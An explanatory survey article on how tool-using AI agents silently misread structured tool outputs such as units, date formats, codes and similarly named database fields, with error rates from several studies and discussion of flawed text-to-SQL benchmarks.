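# How tool-using AI agents misread structured data, and what reduces it

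## What it means for an agent to misread structured data

A tool-using agent is a language model that calls software tools in a loop and acts on what they return. It can, for example, query a hospital's laboratory database, look up hotel rooms or place an order. Much of what these tools return is structured data, meaning tables, database rows, and records in which every value has a named field. A number, a date or a one-letter code in this data can often mean more than one thing. When an agent settles on the wrong meaning, it usually gives a wrong answer or takes a wrong action without any error message.

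### How a record reaches the agent

Suppose a nurse asks an agent whether a patient's last glucose result was normal. The software around the model has given it a list of tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it takes. The model writes a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its inputs, such as a patient number. The software runs the tool and adds the result, called the tool output, to the model's context, which is the text the model uses to produce its next step. The model then replies to the nurse or calls another tool.

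Real tool outputs can be very long. Kate, Rizk and colleagues (2025), in *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?*, collected responses from six web services for things like hotel booking, car hire and company filings, and the average length per service ran from about 24,000 to 74,000 characters. The invented record below is tiny by comparison, but it has all the parts that matter:

`{"test":"GLU","value":5.4,"collected":"03/04/2026","status":"F"}`

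This is JSON, the text format most tools use for their replies. It has four fields. A field is a named slot in a record or a column in a table. In JSON, the field's name comes before the colon and its value comes after. Every value has a data type, which determines its form. Here 5.4 is a number and the other three values are strings, meaning quoted text. JSON has no date type, so dates are written as strings. "GLU" and "F" are codes, or abbreviations whose full meanings are listed elsewhere. A schema describes which fields exist, what types they have and how they are linked.

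None of this determines what the record means. *The JSON Data Interchange Syntax*, the standard from the JavaScript committee TC39, defines only which strings of characters are valid JSON. According to the standard, meaningful exchange requires the producer and consumer to agree separately on what the data means.

A schema sometimes records that agreement, but often in a place that no program checks. The Model Context Protocol is an open standard for connecting models to tools. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) lets a tool declare a schema for its output, and gives the example of a weather tool that returns a temperature of 22.5. The declared type is "number", and only a free-text description beside it mentions Celsius, so a program that validates the output would also accept a Fahrenheit figure. In an example from Model Context Protocol's *Structured Output*, a tool returns 17, the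 schema has "integer", and "degrees Celsius" appears only in the function's description.

Output schemas are optional too. *MCP tool results · server-side field-emission survey*, an individual developer's look at popular open-source servers as of June 2026, lists the GitHub, Notion and Blender servers among those that send JSON as plain text and declare no output schema.

### The definition and the three causes

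Take a value in its context. Let R be the set of readings compatible with everything the agent can see, which includes the record, the tool's description, any schema and the conversation so far. Let r* be the one correct reading, the one that is true of whatever somebody measured or recorded. The agent acts on some reading r. A misreading (short for semantic misinterpretation) happens when the agent parses the data correctly and r is not r*. R then gives the cause:

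- If R contains only r*, the agent had what it needed and picked something else. Evidence was ignored.
- If R contains r* and other readings besides, the agent had to guess. Evidence is missing.
- If R does not contain r*, everything visible points away from the truth. Evidence is wrong.

The glucose record shows how quickly R grows. In mmol/L, the unit that British and Canadian laboratories use, 5.4 is a normal glucose value, equal to about 97 mg/dL in the American unit (the conversion multiplies by roughly 18). But if 5.4 is itself in mg/dL, the patient's life is in danger. In a 2016 joint statement on low glucose in clinical trials, the American and European diabetes associations treat anything under 54 mg/dL as clinically significant hypoglycaemia (low blood sugar), and 5.4 is a tenth of that.

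The date is 3 April if the day comes first and 4 March if the month does. "F" means "Final results" in the result-status table published by HL7, the standards body for health data. An agent without that table could easily take an F in a glucose record to mean "fasting", which would change the range that counts as normal. Two units, two dates and two meanings of "F" make eight possible readings. If the laboratory used mmol/L, day-first dates and the HL7 table, exactly one of the eight is right.

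As it stands, the record is a case of missing evidence. An agent that reports a normal result from 3 April is correct, so by the definition it has not misread the record, but it was lucky, and the same assumptions will fail on the next record from an American laboratory. General knowledge helps with the unit, since a glucose of 5.4 mg/dL is so rare in a living patient that mmol/L is far more likely. The agent could still be wrong, and the rare patient with that reading is the one for whom it matters most. General knowledge doesn't help with the date, because 3 April and 4 March are equally plausible.

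If one line in the tool's description stated that glucose is in mmol/L, that dates put the day before the month, and that status codes come from the HL7 table, only one of the eight readings would remain. An agent that still reported a dangerous low would have ignored evidence. *FAMA* (2026), a study of open-source models in tool-use tasks, describes a failure of this kind, in which the agent takes the wrong value from a large or messy tool output that also contains the right one. Kate and colleagues also saw this failure when a model was asked for the area of one type of hotel room and picked the right field from the record for a different type.

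The evidence would be wrong if the record had a fifth field, "unit", that someone had configured to show mg/dL while the instrument measures in mmol/L. The only interpretation that fits would then be false, so reading the record more closely would not prevent the error and, if anything, would make it more certain. The agent could avoid the error only by doubting the label, for example by asking whether 5.4 mg/dL is a believable number for this patient.

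The causes apply to individual values, so one record can contain both a unit the agent ignored and a date with no stated format. More than one cause can also apply to the same value. For example, an agent might read a 5.4 labeled "GLU", with no unit, as an HbA1c percentage, a different diabetes test on which 5.4 is also normal. The unit was missing, but the agent also ignored the label.

The phrase "can see" in the definition is ambiguous. A data dictionary, a written description of what each field means, may be one tool call away from an agent that never opens it. It makes sense to count that evidence as missing until the agent fetches it, but the fix is to get the agent to open the dictionary, since the explanation already exists.

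Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, tested an agent on biology databases. One database gives each result a score equal to −10 × log10(Q), where Q is a measure of how likely the result is to be a false positive. A score of 20 means Q = 0.01 and a score of 40 means Q = 0.0001, a hundredfold difference. The agent read the score as a generic confidence score. The formula was in the database's documentation, so the agent ignored the evidence if that documentation was in its context, and lacked the evidence if it was not.

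### Four failures that look similar

Researchers who classify agent failures distinguish misread output from similar failures. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists it separately from fabricated evidence and misunderstood questions. In *AgentRx*, a Microsoft study of 170 failed runs, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) sort failures into nine categories, each with yes/no tests. Their category for misread output is wider than the definition above because it includes cases where the agent considered only part of the output, as well as arithmetic slips, which an agent can make even when it has understood the data.

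Malformed JSON is the easiest related problem to distinguish from misreading. If the glucose record is missing a quotation mark, the parser rejects it, and the agent or its software detects the error at once. The borderline case is a record with two fields of the same name, such as "value":5.4 followed by "value":97. This is valid JSON because TC39's standard does not require names to be unique, but many parsers keep only the last value. If the agent sees the raw text, it may misread the ambiguous field. If a parser has already discarded one number, the agent sees a single unexplained value and no evidence of the other.

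An agent that looks up a patient's urine results when the nurse asked about blood has chosen the wrong tool, which is a separate mistake from misreading the results. An agent can choose the right tool and still misread the reply when part of the request fails. In *SilentProbe*, Ye and Dang (2026) sent four versions of one query to a commercial search service that filters by job seniority and company size. In the format the vendor expects, with "vp" for the seniority and a comma in the size range, the query matched 28,417 records. With "vice_president" in place of "vp", it matched none. With a hyphen in place of the comma, it matched 160,884, the same number as with no size filter, so the server had evidently dropped the filter. All four replies carried the HTTP success code. An agent that takes the zero to mean that no vice presidents exist at such companies has misread the result, although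 the reply lacked the evidence needed to interpret it correctly. Ye and Dang blame the service rather than the model.

An agent invents data when it produces a value with no source. Barke and colleagues test for this by asking whether the claim is absent from everything the agent had up to that step. Under a strict reading of this test, an agent that reports "glucose 5.4 mg/dL" from a record with no unit has invented something. But anyone who uses the number has to assume a unit. It is more useful to call this a misreading, because the number came from the tool and the agent filled a gap in its meaning. If the agent had reported a glucose result when the tool returned nothing, that would be invention.

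The last neighbour, the user's vague question, overlaps with misreading so much that no clear line separates them. "Has the sugar been bad lately?" is vague no matter how good the data is. "What was the latest glucose?" is clear as long as each record has one date, but if a second date field shows when the laboratory reported the result, "latest" has two meanings. The ambiguity comes from how the user's words match the available fields, so more exact wording in either would remove it. The test that Barke and colleagues give for an under-specified request shows the same overlap. A request is under-specified if a specific piece of information was absent from the user's text, the context and the tool outputs, and the agent went ahead without it or without asking. The missing unit meets that test as well as any missing detail in a request. The practical difference is who can help, since the nurse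 knows what "latest" was supposed to mean but may not know which unit the laboratory's database uses.

### Why the error is silent

A silent error is a wrong result that raises no error message and looks like a normal answer. Misreadings tend to be silent because the standard checks happen before the agent interprets the result. The Model Context Protocol provides for two kinds of error report. One covers problems with the request itself, such as an unknown tool or a malformed message. The other covers problems in running the tool, such as a failed service, a date in the wrong format or a broken business rule. Neither covers an agent misinterpreting a valid result.

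A program can run without errors and still misread the data. Kate and colleagues had models write short programs to extract answers from tool outputs. The programs from GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet almost never crashed but still gave wrong answers, which the researchers attributed to how the models understood the task or to related problems. A program can also hide an error that would otherwise be obvious. In *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025), a model assumed a column was named "age" when it was "AGE_YRS". It had written its code to continue if a column was missing, so the code ran without crashing and produced averages of 0.0.

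Results from misread data can look correct. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives the example of a patient group defined by visit dates when the question needed diagnosis dates. The query runs and returns a plausible number, so the user has little reason to suspect it.

Singh and colleagues define silent failure more broadly, to include incomplete data, as when a service returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records and the agent presents them as if they were all the records. In their tests, the agent generally told the user about loud failures, such as a refused login, but often did not report silent ones. Of the 91 failures they confirmed, 77 began in the database's programming interface or in the code connecting it to the agent, before the model had read anything. A language model had proposed most of the problems they looked for, so those proportions may not hold elsewhere. They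 do fit the idea that much of the evidence an agent lacks is lost before reaching it.

### Answers and actions

When an agent only answers questions, a person can catch a misreading before acting on it. A nurse who reads "glucose 5.4 mg/dL, critically low" about a patient who is sitting up and chatting will probably go and check. If the agent can also write to the chart, order treatment or pay a bill, the misreading takes effect before anyone has reason to doubt it.

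A recall of glucose meters illustrates how acting on a misread value could cause harm, although the readers were people, not AI agents. In May 2024, Roche recalled 48 meter kits because some meters might display results in mmol/L when users expected mg/dL. According to FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Roche Diabetes Care, Inc., AccuChek Guide Meter* (2024), a user could mistake a result for one about 18 times lower than the true value, then urgently and repeatedly eat sugar to treat low blood sugar they did not have. The meter displayed the unit, so this error would fit the definition above, because the evidence was available but a user could overlook it.

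The second case is much worse, and there the display lacked the evidence needed to tell two conditions apart. Meters from Trividia Health showed the same code, "E-5", for a glucose above 600 mg/dL and for a faulty test strip. FDA's *Risks of Using TRUE METRIX Blood Glucose Monitoring Systems by Trividia Health* (2026) warns that users may delay treatment they need or treat high blood glucose they do not have. By 16 January 2026, the company had reported 114 serious injuries and one death associated with the problem.

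The Model Context Protocol recommends that applications show users the inputs before a call goes out and ask them to confirm sensitive operations. This helps, but it is less effective against misreadings because the prompt may not show the data the agent misread. For example, a prompt to approve glucose gel for a named patient shows the order, but it may leave out the blood sugar reading of 5.4 and the unit the agent assumed, and the order would be sensible if the patient's blood sugar really were that low.

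A misreading does more harm when the agent saves it than when the agent only uses it in an answer. If the agent writes 5.4 mg/dL to the chart, the record no longer shows that the unit was missing, and the next agent to open the chart finds a wrong unit.

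## How often agents misread tool outputs

The true rate of misreading is the share of tool outputs that an agent misinterprets, out of all those it reads. Published figures only approximate this. Some researchers ask models questions about tool outputs and count the wrong answers, but a wrong answer can also come from a formatting error or a miscalculation. Others label what went wrong in failed runs, which leaves out every output the agent read correctly. The figures range from 0.4% to 65%.

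### Wrong answers about real tool outputs

Kate and colleagues came closest to testing only how well a model interprets data. They gave each model a saved JSON response from a web service and a question about it, so the model did not have to choose or call a tool. They wrote 50 question templates, each with a program that computes the correct answer, and filled them in to make 1,298 questions. Of these, 580 ask for a single value, such as how many rooms of a certain type a hotel has left. Another 394 ask for every record that meets a condition, such as the hotels with free parking, and 324 require combining several records into one result.

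The 15 models either answered directly or wrote a Python program to extract the answer. The paper's introduction lists GPT-4o's 77% as the best accuracy. The detailed results cover prompts that did not ask for step-by-step reasoning. In those results, GPT-4o reached at most 75.1%, while GPT-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, reached 83.2%. Both models did best when they wrote programs and were given a schema of the response.

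Accuracy depended heavily on the type of question. When GPT-4o answered directly, without a schema, it got 91.4% of single-value questions right, but only 44.4% of filtering questions and 46.0% of questions that combine records. Writing programs raised its accuracy to 63.7% on filtering and 74.1% on combining records, but lowered it to 72.6% on single values. Claude 4 Sonnet followed the same pattern. Models that read the data themselves usually find a single value, and many of their other errors come from working through long lists rather than from misunderstanding what a field means.

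Without a schema, GPT-4o answered 30% of all questions wrong and Claude 4 Sonnet 38%. Nearly all of these errors were silent, because the models' programs almost never crashed. The figures are upper limits on misreading, because the scoring also marked answers wrong for containing an unwanted word or unit. Kate and colleagues also had another language model judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. Accuracy was still well below 90%, even though, they warn, this model often accepted wrong answers.

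To find out what the errors were, the researchers read through 50 failures by GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. Most fell into four categories, though they did not report how many fell into each:

- **Wrong record.** The model picked the right field from the wrong part of the response. Asked for the arrival airport of flight 1406, for example, a model answered Stockholm. The record described a journey from Munich to Stockholm with a change in Helsinki, and flight 1406 was only the first leg. The model ignored evidence it had.
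- **Similar field names.** The hotel-room service returns "name", "room_name" and "name_without_policy", which hold different values, and models picked the wrong one. If nothing in the response explains the difference, the evidence is missing.
- **Wrong format.** The model ignored an instruction about the form of the answer, for example by returning a small JSON record when the question asked for just the value. This is not a misreading.
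- **Crashed program.** The model's code assumed the wrong data type or the wrong structure. This error is not silent.

In a further test, the researchers cut each response to the parts needed for the answer, which reduced the average length from about 61,000 characters to about 5,000. Accuracy rose by 8 to 38 percentage points, depending on the model. An agent could not do this itself, because the researchers used their own answer programs to decide what to cut. But the large gain suggests that many errors came from having to find the relevant records and fields among irrelevant ones.

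### Queries that run but answer a different question

Mahmud and Kandogan (2026), in *Exploring the Semantic Gap in Agentic Data Systems*, studied requests whose wording needs interpretation, such as "find unusually risky loans". In the test by Kate and colleagues, by contrast, the question is usually clear but the data is cluttered. Mahmud and Kandogan wrote 250 requests about finance, human resources and New York traffic collisions, and kept the 236 that were feasible. An agent built on GPT-4o turned each request into a database query. The agent could see the schema, column descriptions, summary statistics and sample values.

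The two researchers inspected every query and its result, and counted a failure when the query ran successfully but reflected a different interpretation from the one in the request. This happened in 153 of the 236 cases (65%).

They then tested the agent on questions from BIRD, a public benchmark for turning ordinary-language questions into database queries (text-to-SQL). It failed in the same way on 19 of 31 finance questions (61%) and on 88 of 130 questions that BIRD's creators had labelled challenging (68%). The finance data in the main study also came from BIRD, so the 31 questions test the agent on new wording more than on new data.

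Mahmud and Kandogan sort the 153 failures into five classes but do not say which classes count as misreading data. The last column below shows whether each class fits the definition of misreading.

| What went wrong | Share of the 153 | Example | Misread data or vague request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent made up a threshold for a comparative word | 28% | "Severe collisions" became collisions with at least 10 people injured | Vague request |
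| The agent judged a process from a single row | 26% | "Sustained negative balance" became any balance below zero | Misunderstood request, and vague about how long is "sustained" |
| The agent guessed at an official definition | 19% | "Reportable transactions" became those above 50,000 | Missing definition, which the user may not know either |
| The agent used a field as evidence for something it does not measure | 14% | "Most demanding job titles" became the titles with the most listings | Misread data |
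| The agent calculated a quantity wrongly | 13% | "Total repayment" became the loan amount plus all the payments, which counts the principal twice | Misread data in some cases, wrong formula in others |

By this sorting, at most 27% of the failures are misread data, or about 41 of the 236 requests (17%). Adding the official definitions brings the figure to about 30%. One argument for adding them is that an organisation could write its reporting threshold into a data dictionary, just as it could write down a column's unit. The argument against is that "reportable" is the user's word and appears nowhere in the data, so an agent that reads every transaction amount correctly can still choose the wrong threshold.

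With the vague requests, it is debatable whether the agent was wrong. For "unusually large withdrawals", the agent used a fixed limit of 10,000, while Mahmud and Kandogan suggest using withdrawals more than two standard deviations above the average. Their rule takes the rest of the data into account, but it is also a convention, and a bank's fraud team might well prefer the fixed limit. The 65% therefore partly measures how often the agent's choice differed from the one the researchers considered sensible.

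### Labels on failed runs

Barke and colleagues studied the traces (step-by-step logs) of 170 failed agent runs and labelled each one by the first error from which the agent did not recover. The most common label was misinterpretation of tool output, with 52 runs, or 31%. It accounted for 8 of 39 failures in simulated retail customer service, 14 of 42 in diagnosing cloud-computing incidents, 15 of 44 in web and file tasks, and 15 of 45 in a mixture of other tasks.

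The label also covers misread web pages and messages from other agents, so not all of those 52 runs are misreadings of structured data. Even when the data is structured, the cause may be unclear. In one run, the agent looked up a product and reported 11 available T-shirt options, which didn't match the tool's reply. It may have overlooked a field showing that some options were out of stock, or it may have miscounted.

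In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) marked every error in 148 traces from web-research and software-repair agents, including errors that did not affect the outcome, and found 841. One of their labels is "Tool Output Misinterpretation", but formatting errors and ignored instructions account for 353 of the errors (42%). They describe misinterpretation as easier to recover from than, for example, a failed service. This is compatible with the high share that Barke and colleagues found, because their 52 runs include only cases in which the agent did not recover.

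*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* reports the lowest figure. The researchers had groups of models debate questions in medicine, finance, coding and other fields, then used language models to label 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer. A debate could have several labels. Only 14 debates (0.4%) were labeled "Tool/evidence output misread", although 1,430 (45%) had some failure in using tools or evidence.

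The number is so low partly because neighbouring labels cover similar errors. "Evidence retrieval or mapping failure", with 715 debates, includes cases in which the agents had the evidence but connected it to the wrong entity. The flight 1406 error would fit there. Another label, for calculation and representation errors, covers mistakes with units and applied to 149 debates. Moving a tenth of the 715 debates into the "misread" category would make it six times as large.

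### Why the rates cannot be pooled

| Study | Counted as an error | Out of | Share | Models that made the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kate and colleagues | Any wrong answer | 1,298 questions | 17% for GPT-oss-120b and 25% for GPT-4o, at their best | 15 models, up to Claude 4 Sonnet |
| Mahmud and Kandogan | A query that ran but interpreted the request differently | 236 requests | 65% | GPT-4o |
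| Barke and colleagues | A misread tool output from which the run did not recover | 170 failed runs | 31% | GPT-4o in the retail runs, various agents in the rest |
| *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* | A misread tool output or piece of evidence | 3,211 failed debates | 0.4% | Open-weight models, from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-oss-120b |

The figures in the second-to-last column can't be meaningfully averaged, because they are shares of different things. For example, Barke and colleagues ran 115 retail tasks, of which 39 failed, 8 of them because of a misread output. Misreading therefore caused 21% of the failures but affected the outcome of only 7% of the tasks. If a better model avoided 16 of the 31 other failures but none of the misreadings, misreading's share of failures would rise to 35%, while its share of tasks would still be 7%.

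Counting only failed runs also misses misreadings that did no damage. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* used a model to label 500 successful debates without telling it how they ended. Errors with tools or evidence appeared in 39% of the successful debates and 38% of the failed ones. This category is too broad to show much about misreading, but the results show that failed runs alone aren't enough to measure how often such errors happen.

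Public reports of failures are also biased toward errors that somebody noticed. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) applied one set of labels to 397 failures described in research papers and 1,196 found in public discussions and code changes on GitHub. The label closest to misreading, "Perception Interpretation Failure", made up 8.6% of the failures from papers and 1.0% of those from GitHub. Failures of outside services and tools made up 2.8% of those from papers and 26.3% of those from GitHub. Li and colleagues warn that neither set shows how common a failure is in practice, and they leave the cause of the gap open. One plausible cause is that developers will report a service that returns an error but may never notice a silent error.

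Error counts can also depend on which person or model assigns the labels. Barke and colleagues had three people label the same 30 runs, and their agreement was 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. This shows that people can apply those nine categories consistently, but another team might define the categories differently. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) reports that annotators of the TRAIL traces sometimes marked an error at the tool's output and sometimes at the model's next step, even for related problems, and that some of their explanations contradicted the text they had marked.

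Language models do worse as judges. In *EDGE*, Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026) asked several models to find the errors that people had marked in the TRAIL traces. They scored the models with F1, which penalises both missed errors and false alarms and is 100 for a perfect match. On the web-research traces, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 33.5 and the Qwen models 12.4. Changing the judge could therefore produce a very different distribution of errors for the same runs.

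Finally, the studies differ in how ambiguous their material is, because the researchers choose it. Kate and colleagues took 519 of their questions, or 40%, from the hotel-room service with three similar name fields. With fewer questions from that service, the same models could have had a different overall accuracy. Their set also leaves out responses too long for a context of about 65,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), although length makes the task harder. When they lengthened responses from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens, accuracy fell by 7% for GPT-4o and by 91% for Mistral Large.

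Deshpande and colleagues added rules such as limits on output length to the software-repair tasks, partly to provoke errors. This probably increased the share of errors that were ignored instructions and so reduced the share of every other type. In the debate study, some groups were given only the question and had no tool output to misread, but their failures are still in the denominator.

### Whether stronger models remove the problem

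All these rates come from models that are now old. Kate and colleagues tested the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, and Mahmud and Kandogan also used GPT-4o for a paper published in 2026. Current models are far more capable, so 25% and 65% are not reliable estimates of the error rate of an agent built today.

The older results somewhat support the idea that better models will solve much of the problem. GPT-oss-120b correctly answered 96.6% of the questions that combine records when it wrote programs with a schema, and Claude 4 Sonnet correctly answered 95.7% of the single-value questions directly. Choosing the best model and method for each question type in hindsight would give about 90% accuracy overall. Most of the remaining errors would be in the filtering questions, where no model in these results scored above 75.9%.

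Size alone did not help much, however. Llama 3 405B has almost six times as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) as Llama 3.3 70B, but it scored 70.1% and the smaller model scored 71.3% when both wrote programs with a schema. The comparison is imperfect because the smaller model is a later version, which is also a reason not to treat a model's strength as a single quantity. Llama 3 405B was slightly better on single-value questions and worse on the other two types.

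How much a better model helps should depend on which of the three causes led to the misreading. If the evidence is in the context, a better model should ignore it less often, so errors like the flight 1406 one should become rare. If the evidence is missing, a more capable model can make a better guess, or notice that it is guessing and look for documentation, but it can't work out from the record alone which of two equally plausible fields the organisation uses. Capability probably helps least when the evidence is wrong, as with the mislabelled glucose unit.

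Mahmud and Kandogan also argue that the failures they observed come from the relationship between a concept and its calculation, and would not be specific to one system. They tested only one system, though, and leave other models and richer documentation to future work. Their agent had column descriptions and sample values but no policies or metric definitions, so a stronger model would still have had to guess what counts as a reportable transaction.

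A fair test of a current model would rerun the same questions and score those answerable from the visible data separately from those that depend on an unstated convention. Accuracy on the first group could approach 100%. On the second, a high score might only mean that the model's guesses happened to match the researchers' answers, so the test should also give credit when the model says that the data does not determine the answer.

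## Fields with similar names or undocumented meanings

The words in a request rarely match a field's name exactly, so an agent has to work out which field holds the data the user wants. Database researchers call this step schema linking. If the agent picks a field that exists but means something else, it gets no error message.

### How an agent gets from a word to a field

Zhang, Miao and Wang (2026), in *The Case for Text-to-SQL Friendly Logical Database Design*, give an example from a chemistry database. An agent is asked how many chemical compounds are carcinogenic. It has to match "compounds" to the table "molecule", find the column that records carcinogenicity, and choose the right value. Apart from an identifier, the table has only one column, "label", which contains "+" and "-". The model in their test found the right column but picked "-", so it counted the compounds that are not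 carcinogenic. When the researchers showed it the same column under the name "carcinogenic_flag", it picked "+".

An agent may also see a description of the column, a few sample values and the neighbouring columns. The table's name can matter a lot. "CURRENT_BAL_AMT", an example from *Automatic Prompt Engineering with No Task Cues and No Tuning* (2026), is easy to understand in a table called "Customer Account", but on its own it could be the balance of a loan, a gift card or a supplier's account. *Columbo* (2025), a system that uses language models to expand abbreviated column names, was between 1.3% and 22.9% less accurate when it could see only the column names.

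### When two fields both fit

Fields with identical names are even harder to tell apart than "name" and "room_name", the hotel-room fields that models confused in the test by Kate and colleagues. A motor-racing database in the BIRD benchmark has two columns called "points" in different tables, one for the points from a single race and the other for the running total. A driver who scores 10, 8 and 6 in three races has 10, 8 and 6 in the first column and 10, 18 and 24 in the second. Adding up the first column gives the correct total of 24, while adding up the second gives 52.

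Zhu and Choi (2026), in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, describe a question asking for the driver with the most points scored. The reference query, which defines the correct answer, used the per-race column, while the model used the running total. The question could mean points in one race, a season or a career, so the mismatch may come from that ambiguity rather than from the model misreading either column.

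"Fresno schools" caused the same kind of disagreement. Fresno is both a city and a county in California, and the database has a column for each. The model filtered by city and the reference query by county.

These two cases come from an audit of everything their system still got wrong. Zhu and Choi had trained Kimi-K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, on corrected text-to-SQL data. They tested it on two corrected versions of the same 498 BIRD questions. One version has corrections to the questions, the supporting notes and the reference queries, and the other has corrections only to the reference queries. The model scored 94.2% and 93.0%, about the same as the 92.96% that BIRD reports for people. That left 64 failures, which two of the researchers sorted by hand:

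| Blamed on | What differed | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | Which columns to return, or in what form | 20 |
| Ambiguous question | What to count or filter, and how to treat ties | 15 |
| Ambiguous question | Which entity, column or value the words refer to | 9 |
| Model | Missed a filter the database requires, or misread a value | 12 |
| Model | Wrong join, output or calculation | 5 |
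| Model | Ignored the supporting note | 3 |

In nine of the 996 answers (about 0.9%), the model failed to match words to the intended entity, column or value. This rate is low, but the model had been trained on similar questions, and BIRD supplies column descriptions and notes that many real databases lack.

Some of the failures blamed on the model are also misreadings. One question asked for an average price per item, and the model divided the sum of the "Price" column by the sum of the "Amount" column, although "Price" was already the price of one unit. If a customer buys 10 units at 2 euros and 30 units at 4 euros, the true average is 140/40, or 3.50 euros, but the model's formula gives 6/40, or 0.15. Another question asked for "all types of cards". The note pointed to the columns "subtypes" and "supertypes", but the model returned a column called "type", which was the more obvious match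 by name.

### When the reference answer is the doubtful one

Zhu and Choi treat the reference answers as correct throughout, yet they describe the model's reading as valid in 44 of the 64 failures. If those 44 counted as right, the model's accuracy across both versions would be 98%. That figure overstates how often users would be satisfied, since someone who meant Fresno County would still get the wrong list of schools. The researchers also have an interest in blaming the questions, and another pair of judges might have classified the failures differently. But an agent can't be expected to guess "county" from the word "Fresno", so its score depends partly on luck if choosing "city" is marked wrong.

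Zhu and Choi had experts check about 2,500 examples from BIRD's training data, and 61% contained at least one error. The experts corrected 52% of the reference queries, 26% of the questions and 18% of the notes. They also found false column descriptions. In a table of people, the columns "professor" and "student" both had the description "0: professor, 1: student". By that description, someone with a 0 under "professor" and a 1 under "student" would be both, but a 1 under "professor" actually means that the person is a professor. An agent that closely follows wrong evidence like this will misread the column.

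The tests have similar problems. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit by Jin and colleagues that found errors in 52.8% of BIRD Mini-Dev, a widely used test set, and in 62.8% of Spider 2.0-Snow, a benchmark with larger databases. The most common reason was that the people who wrote the answers had misread the data or the schema. Correcting the BIRD errors moved some systems by up to nine places on the leaderboard. Zhu and Choi also co-wrote that audit, so the two sets of figures are not fully independent.

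Benchmarks can also accept a query that misreads the data. The usual score is execution accuracy, the share of questions for which the generated query returns the same result as the reference query. A wrong query can match by coincidence. In one of Zhu and Choi's examples, the question needed the average total of a customer's orders, but the model averaged the prices of individual items. The results matched because each of that customer's orders contained one item. During training, a program that tests whether two queries are equivalent rejected an average of 32.8% of the queries that had returned the right result.

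### Descriptive and cryptic names

If names are the main clue to what fields mean, agents should perform much worse when those names are replaced with meaningless codes. Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?*, tested this on 135 tasks over 30 databases by giving every table and column an opaque name such as "c_06e4c" and leaving the data unchanged. The agent worked through a semantic layer, software between the database and the user that stores agreed business definitions. The agent could see the business terms and their descriptions, but not the names in the database itself.

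In one condition the agent had to guess the table and column names from the business terms. In another it could call a tool to look them up. The table shows the share of tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Guessing, original names | Guessing, opaque names | Lookup, original names | Lookup, opaque names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.8% | 22.2% | 88.4% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 51.6% | 14.8% | 64.2% | 60.7% |
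| Qwen3.5-9B | 16.8% | 6.2% | 20.7% | 17.8% |

Gemini guessed well when the names were descriptive. The 22.2% overstates how well it handled opaque names, because some descriptions included sample queries that used them. None of the three models ever succeeded on the 24 tasks whose descriptions gave no such hint. With the lookup tool, Gemini hardly needed descriptive names, because the meanings were recorded where it could find them.

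The fall in the guessing condition mostly reflects visible errors, though, because an agent that makes up a column name usually gets an error message. The test did not include the dangerous case, in which a real column has a misleading name and the error can go unnoticed.

In a first version of the renamed databases, 213 of the 2,312 descriptions were misleading because they still cited the old names. An agent with a tool that translates business terms into queries solved 69.1% of the tasks with those descriptions and 79.0% after the researchers updated them. The researchers attribute about half of the difference to queries in which the agent used the outdated names.

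Effects are smaller in less extreme tests. In 2021, *KaggleDBQA* replaced obscure column names with plain ones, for example "t_fed_rev" with "total federal revenue". Plain names and column descriptions together raised accuracy by 5%. Zhang and colleagues report gains of up to 4.2% from combining better names with two other changes to how the database is presented to the model, so names alone may have contributed less. They also cite an earlier study, SNAILS, in which clearer names raised accuracy by 5–10%.

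These results are compatible. Most names in public benchmarks are readable, so better names add little. Some are not, such as BIRD's column "A2", which holds the name of a district. To interpret a column like that, a model has to rely almost entirely on the description. *Synthetic SQL Column Descriptions and Their Impact on Text-to-SQL Performance* (2024) replaced all of BIRD's column names with such codes, and accuracy improved significantly when the model also received detailed descriptions.

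### Meanings that only the organisation knows

Business databases contain far more obscure names than public benchmarks do. *Unveiling Challenges for LLMs in Enterprise Data Engineering* (Bodensohn, Brackmann and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 100 widely used tables of real customer data from SAP, one of the largest makers of business software. The models had to choose each column's meaning from a list. An SAP table typically has dozens of columns, with names like "LAND1" for a customer's country, and 43% of the cells are empty.

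The researchers first gave the models a list of about 200 possible meanings, as in public benchmarks, and then all 5,089 that occur in the data. Many of these are close together and very specific, such as "Amount Difference in Local Currency". Finally, they scored the models only on columns that SAP's customers had added themselves. The scores are F1 values, where 1 is perfect:

| Model | Public sports tables | SAP, 200 meanings | SAP, 5,089 meanings | SAP, customer-defined columns |
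|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Scores drop most when the test moves to SAP's data, before the list gets longer. The models relied almost entirely on table and column names. In a separate run, GPT-4o scored 0.24 when it could see those names and 0.04 when it could see only the values. With names visible, the models did about as well when every cell was empty.

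Part of the problem was the width of the tables rather than missing knowledge. When the researchers asked GPT-4o about one column at a time, with the whole table in view, its score rose from 0.27 to 0.52, at about twelve times the cost. Newer models would probably handle wide tables better, and they may also know more of SAP's standard names, which are publicly documented.

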